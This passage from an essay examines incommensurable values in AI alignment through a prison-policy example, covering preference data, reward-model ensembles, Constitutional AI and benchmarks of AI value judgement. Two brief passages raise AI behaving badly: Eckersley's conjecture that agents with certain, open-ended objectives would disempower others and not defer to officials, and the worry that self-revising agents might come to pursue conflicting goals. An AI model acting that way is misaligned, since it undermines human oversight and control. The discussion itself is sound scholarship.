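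One of the three consequences Wang describes is the *blockage problem*, which arises when no exact set of weights is correct, so developers have nothing exact to align an agent with. Suppose all the experts the ministry consults are certain that any price from $100,000 to $250,000 for an offence is reasonable, and that no price in this range is better than the others. They conclude that S and R are incommensurable. A programmer who must enter one number might choose the midpoint, $175,000. The program would then report that S is better by $2.5m, which none of the experts believes.

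Ordinary software has always had this limitation, and Wang accepts that people have lived with it. The problem becomes more serious as developers build agents for a wider range of tasks and supervise them less.

The *untrustworthiness problem* is that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. If Sartre's pupil had chosen easily between his mother and the Free French, we would think something was wrong with him, and Wang expects people to feel the same about such an agent. Tetlock's experiment gives this some support, since participants were more outraged by a hospital director who chose quickly between two dying boys than by one who agonised. But distrust doesn't show that the agent chooses badly, and a designer could reduce it by adding a pause and a sympathetic message. It is a more serious problem if an official reads "S: +$2.5m" and can't tell that the experts consider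 the choice open.

The *unreliability problem* concerns the data that developers use to teach AI systems what people value.

### What a forced choice hides

Developers often train AI systems by showing people two answers to a question and asking which is better. In Wang's example, someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. The record of her choice is the same whether she preferred Lisbon, was torn and picked it arbitrarily, or was torn at first and then talked herself into preferring it.

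Training can add a further distortion. One standard method gives each option a score, and assumes that if A has score *a* and B has score *b*, the chance that someone chooses A is

1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2.2 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 90%. Suppose 100 officials compare S, S+ and R in pairs. S+ is the same policy as S with an extra $1m, so 99 of them choose it over S. They split evenly between S and R, and also between S+ and R.

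| Comparison | Officials' choices | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| S+ over S | 99% | 81% |
| S+ over R | 50% | 68% |
| S over R | 50% | 32% |

No set of scores can reproduce the officials' choices. The two even splits require S and S+ to each have the same score as R, but then the officials would also have split evenly between S and S+. The best-fitting scores get all three percentages wrong. They understate the clear preference between S and S+, and they predict a preference in the two comparisons where the officials split evenly. Asking another 10,000 officials wouldn't help if they answered in the same proportions.

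The even splits don't prove that any official finds S and R incommensurable. Fifty officials with ℓ at 0.2 and fifty with ℓ at 0.5 would together give almost the same answers, although each has a complete ranking. A single set of scores misrepresents the officials either way. The ministry could find out which explanation is right by asking the same people again a month later.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Wang discusses, propose aligning AI systems with the norms of their roles instead of with preferences. Wang replies that such norms can conflict too. A probation assistant, for example, might have to both protect the public and help offenders rebuild their lives. Wang also expects developers to keep using preference data because it is plentiful and the alternatives depend more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

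Developers could let people answer "neither is better, and they aren't equal". Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty, and thinks the few experts who could would not be representative. But people wouldn't need to know the theory. They could leave a pair unranked, as Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects could, and the questioner could then slightly improve one option and ask again.

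Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that some systems already let people express uncertainty or indifference, and interpret that answer either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good. He thinks developers sometimes need a third interpretation, that the person is torn between objectives that can't be traded off against each other.

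### Language models and written principles

A large language model, which learns to predict text, can discuss S and R at length and call the choice hard, but Wang doesn't think this solves the identification problem. Wang sees a model that recommends Lisbon as closer to playing the role of someone who chooses than to weighing its own objectives, since it has no wish to eat seafood there. Wang may be right about what happens inside the model. But if a ministry let a model decide whom to release, its trade-offs would affect the prisoners just as much whether or not it counted as a decision-maker.

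Researchers can look for these trade-offs by treating a model's answers as choices. Suppose they ask a model many times to choose between S and R, varying the number of extra offences that S causes. It picks S in 90% of runs at 100 extra offences, 50% at 300 and 10% at 500. If they assume our usual prices for everything else, the even split at 300 implies a price of $180,000 per offence.

This inference assumes that the model's answers reflect a complete ranking with some random error. The same percentages could occur if the model had no stable ranking for anything between 100 and 500 offences, and small changes in wording decided each answer. Wang similarly criticises several studies that test models against economic theories, including one by Bini and colleagues (2026), for assuming that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent.

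Buyl and colleagues (2025) study dilemmas, asking when a model needs discretion because its principles conflict. Wang objects that conflicting principles don't establish incommensurability. A principle of saving money favours S and a principle of preventing crime favours R, but they would conflict even for an official who had an exact exchange rate between money and crime. Wang concludes that no study has shown that language models can identify incommensurable options.

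Wang also says that behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This is right about uncertainty, since a person who is unsure which policy is better may remain unsure after a $1m improvement. It is less convincing about equality, because the small improvement test can be run on behaviour. If a model splits its choices evenly between S and R, and still does so when S+ replaces S, its answers don't fit a ranking on which S and R are equal. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would have to check that the model had taken the extra $1m into account.

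Developers also train models on written principles, a method known as *Constitutional AI*. Spizzirri objects that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. English law leaves a similar conflict unresolved because it lists the purposes of sentencing without weighting them. A model trained to "protect the public" and "use prison as little as possible" would still have to favour one or the other in particular cases. Wang argues that developers settle such trade-offs during training, when they build the reward model that scores answers. The trained model may then consistently favour safety or liberty, although its written principles contain no weights.

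Spizzirri concludes from Berlin's pluralism that no consistent utility function can fully represent human values. Berlin's view doesn't establish this, because values that differ in kind may still allow a complete ranking. To show that a scoring system must misrepresent people's values, we need evidence that people have no ranking of particular options, such as S and R.

### Reward models that disagree

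Wang's proposed solution to the identification problem is to give an agent several reward models instead of one. The models score options on the same objectives but with slightly different weights, and the agent prefers an option only if all of them do. This puts into practice the idea that incommensurability comes from several permissible rankings. Suppose four reward models price an offence between $100,000 and $250,000 and agree on everything else. Their scores, in millions of dollars, are:

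| Price of an offence | S | S+ | R | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 60 | 61 | 20 | 0 |
| $150,000 | 45 | 46 | 30 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 30 | 31 | 40 | 0 |
| $250,000 | 15 | 16 | 50 | 0 |

All four models rank K last and S+ above S, so the agent has clear preferences there. Two models rank S above R and the other two rank R above S, so the agent reports a hard choice between S and R. It reports the same for S+ and R, as the small improvement test requires. The improvement would have to exceed $35m before all four models ranked shorter sentences above R. Policy E scores the same as S in every model, so the agent reports the two as equally good.

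Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. It would probably be more expensive and slower than a single model. The delay could be dangerous in a car that has to brake, but it would matter much less to a ministry that has months to choose a prison bill.

If an official averaged the four scores, S would win by $37.5m to $35m. If she chose the policy with the best worst case, R would win, because its lowest score is $20m and S's is $15m. The ministry would learn more from this disagreement than from either result. Engineers often use the second rule in *robust optimisation*, a group of methods for decisions under uncertainty. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that a correct set of weights exists but is unknown.

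### Who sets the range?

The range of prices can decide the result. Every model would favour S if the highest price were $170,000 instead of $250,000, and R if the lowest were $190,000. Adding a model that prices an offence at $350,000 would lead the agent to report a hard choice between S and K too, because that model ranks S below K.

Wang says that the models should reflect the permissible trade-offs, but the ministry still has to decide who determines what is permissible. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) emphasise how much power developers have over such decisions. They describe a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs and got false matches, 40% of them for people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the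 confidence threshold lower than recommended for such a task, so the dispute over a technical setting was also about who may expose the public to false matches.

The three authors want people to be able to dissent while developers design, train and deploy a system. For the ministry, this could mean publishing the range of prices and letting prisoners, victims and taxpayers challenge it before anyone runs the program. The ministry should also publish the $180,000 threshold, so everyone can see which changes to the range would alter the result.

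A later paper with the same main title, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), applies Chang's idea of parity to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, and concludes that weighing their values is inherently political. This usefully corrects the idea that engineers can settle the weights among themselves, but it can also blur the distinction between disagreement and incommensurability. If the four reward models represent four campaign groups, each group may have a complete ranking, and the conflict shows only that the groups disagree. If the models instead represent weightings that a single reasonable official could adopt, S and R are incommensurable for her.

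The ensemble would classify the choice as hard in either case, but the two cases call for different responses. Requiring unanimity among campaign groups would give each one a veto. A group that priced an offence at $350,000 could then stop the agent from ever preferring S to K.

### Objectives that admit uncertainty

Eckersley also thinks that systems making high-stakes decisions should not rank every pair of outcomes, and he includes risk tools in criminal justice among his examples. He starts from theorems in population ethics, which asks how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing. Each theorem takes several appealing principles and shows that together they lead to a cycle. The same thing can happen with prisons. Suppose people accept these principles:

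- A reform should not create more victims, so K is better than S.
- The state should shorten sentences before it spends money on buildings, so S is better than R.
- The state should not leave prisons squalid when it can afford to repair them, so R is better than K.

A system that ranks all three policies must violate at least one principle. Eckersley shows that a system can avoid this only by leaving at least two comparisons open. If it left only the comparison between K and S open, it would still rank S above R and R above K. By transitivity, it would then have to rank S above K, so that comparison would not be open.

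His other method gives each complete ranking a probability. Every ranking of K, S and R violates at least one of the three principles, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1. This means at least one principle has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated. For a cycle of *n* + 1 steps, that minimum is 1/(*n* + 1).

Leaving comparisons open allows for incommensurability, whereas assigning probabilities to rankings fits more naturally with the idea that one ranking is correct but we don't know which. Eckersley accepts that the correct ranking may be unknowable.

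A system that leaves comparisons open still needs a way to act. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, and treating the open options as equally good. Doing nothing would be a poor choice for our ministry because it means keeping K, which all four reward models rank last.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. The four reward models suggest a reason for caution. They rank S and R differently, but an agent using them would be certain that K is the worst policy. If officials wanted to keep K, the agent's uncertainty about the price of an offence would give it no reason to defer to them.

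### Would greater capability settle it?

More capable AI could help with facts, for example by improving the estimate of 300 extra offences under S. But all four reward models would rank S above R only if the true number were below 160, and all four would rank R above S only if it were above 700. If a better forecast confirmed the figure of 300, their rankings would still differ.

A more capable system might also find better policies. Doing both S and R scores between $65m and $80m across the four reward models, and in each model it scores higher than any of the three policies. If parliament allowed only one bill, the system might find a way to select prisoners for release so that S led to only 100 extra offences. S would then score higher than R in all four models. Officials could agree on this improvement without agreeing on the price of an offence, but they would probably then ask whether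 to release even more people and face the same trade-off again.

New options can also change what the criteria mean, which Spizzirri calls the *extended frame problem*. Suppose a system proposes to release 1,000 people and have software watch them at home all day. In our table, this would count as 1,000 person-years of liberty, because the ministry defined liberty as time outside prison. It chose that definition without considering homes so much like cells. A system that kept using it could score very well while giving people little of what they value about being free.

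Whether a more capable AI could find the missing weights depends on which account of hard comparisons is right. If Regan is right that one option is always better than, worse than or equal to the other, there may be an exact weight for an offence, and a better reasoner might discover it. If "better" is vague, there is no exact weight to discover. If S and R are on a par, even a perfect reasoner would conclude that neither is better. Spizzirri sides with Berlin and writes that "there is no right weighting to know", but a follower of Regan would deny this.

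An optimist can point out that moral argument has ruled out weightings before. Many people once gave almost no weight to the interests of slaves, and hardly anyone would defend that now. A better reasoner might rule out more. The case for convergence is stronger than it first appears, because the reasoner wouldn't have to find a single correct price. A good argument against every price below $185,000 would be enough, since R is better than S at every price above that.

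But further reasoning could widen the range by uncovering considerations everyone had missed. Agreement among AI systems would also be weak evidence, since they may have learned from much the same text. If five systems all recommended a price of $190,000, the official would still need reasons she could understand and explain to prisoners and victims.

### How would anyone measure progress?

McCay, who has written about AI and incommensurability since 2018, thinks the problem could slow the automation of work such as law, where people have to weigh justice against efficiency. He uses the word "superishintelligence" for a system that excels at other cognitive tasks but can't rationally resolve such conflicts. He proposes "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability", named after Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers.

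In a later post, *An incommensurability benchmark?*, McCay asks what a good test would look like. Anthropic, an AI company, had written that people still have an advantage in research judgment, including choosing which problems matter. McCay thinks AI systems may have to deal with incommensurable values to make such choices well.

Our example suggests some questions for the test. A system should prefer S+ to S, and this comparison would catch one that calls every choice hard. If it values a year of liberty at $50,000, it should rate S and E equally good. If it says that S and R are incommensurable, adding $1m or listing the policies in a different order shouldn't change its answer. These questions test only consistency, and a system could pass them while being wrong about S and R. Philosophers would also disagree about the answer key, since Regan would reject "incommensurable" as a correct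 answer to any question.

Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, doubts that such tests can show progress. He accepts that people's value judgements are fallible and that AI could in principle make better ones. But measuring this would require a metric or a panel of judges, and choosing either involves a value judgement. He also warns that apparent progress could come from people deferring to AI. If a system's agreement with officials rises from 60% of cases to 90% over five years, the system may have improved, or the officials may have started asking it before they answered.

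Prewitt contrasts this with chess, where players have good reason to learn from computers because the rules determine who wins. A consistency test can reveal contradictions whatever we think about the underlying values, so he goes too far when he says that attempts to measure AI's moral judgement will never tell us anything worth taking seriously. But his warning about agreement is sound, and testers should record people's answers before showing them the machine's.

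### Who makes the commitment?

Wang argues that an agent that correctly reports that S and R are incommensurable then faces the *resolution problem*. People can sometimes reconsider what they want and come to prefer one option without learning any new facts. Tossing a coin picks an option but leaves the person without a preference. According to Wang, no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within frameworks that people designed. Wang presents this as a judgement about current technology, not a proof, so future systems could overturn it.

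It isn't clear that we should want AI agents to resolve hard choices by changing their own objectives. An agent that could do so might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours, and its decisions could become harder to explain. Wang also suggests that people may want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves. But Wang thinks we could hold AI agents accountable for hard choices only if they resolved them instead of picking at random, though most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all. It is also unclear how a minister's commitment could give prisoners a reason to accept her choice, and a program's commitment would be even harder to justify to them.

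Wang quotes a 2024 chapter in which Chang discusses the philosopher Bryce Goodman's view that hard choices put a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions. Chang argues that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person, which fits her theory of will-based reasons. If a minister creates a reason by committing herself to R, a program that correctly predicts her commitment doesn't create the reason, because she hasn't yet committed.

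Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means, or explain why machines must recognise hard choices when people have long relied on software that can't. Wang adds that waiting for a person can defeat the purpose of automation and, in a car, could be dangerous. These objections are strongest for fast or frequent decisions, whereas a ministry that chooses one prison bill a year can easily wait for a minister.

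Bail is more difficult. An official who finds every ℓ from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable would face a hard choice about six months' detention whenever it would prevent between 0.1 and 0.25 serious offences on average. If 3,000 of 10,000 defendants fell within that range, officials would have to make 3,000 commitments. Hurried officials might accept whichever option the program listed first. Even careful officials might release one defendant and detain another with the same risk, because they had committed to different values.

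The ministry could instead publicly commit to one cut-off, say 0.2, and let the program apply it to everyone. A person would still have made the value judgement, and defendants with the same risk would get the same treatment. But judges would need the power to depart from the cut-off when a case involved something the program didn't measure, such as a defendant being his mother's only carer. The ministry would also have to review the cut-off regularly so that it remained a deliberate commitment and didn't become just another software setting.
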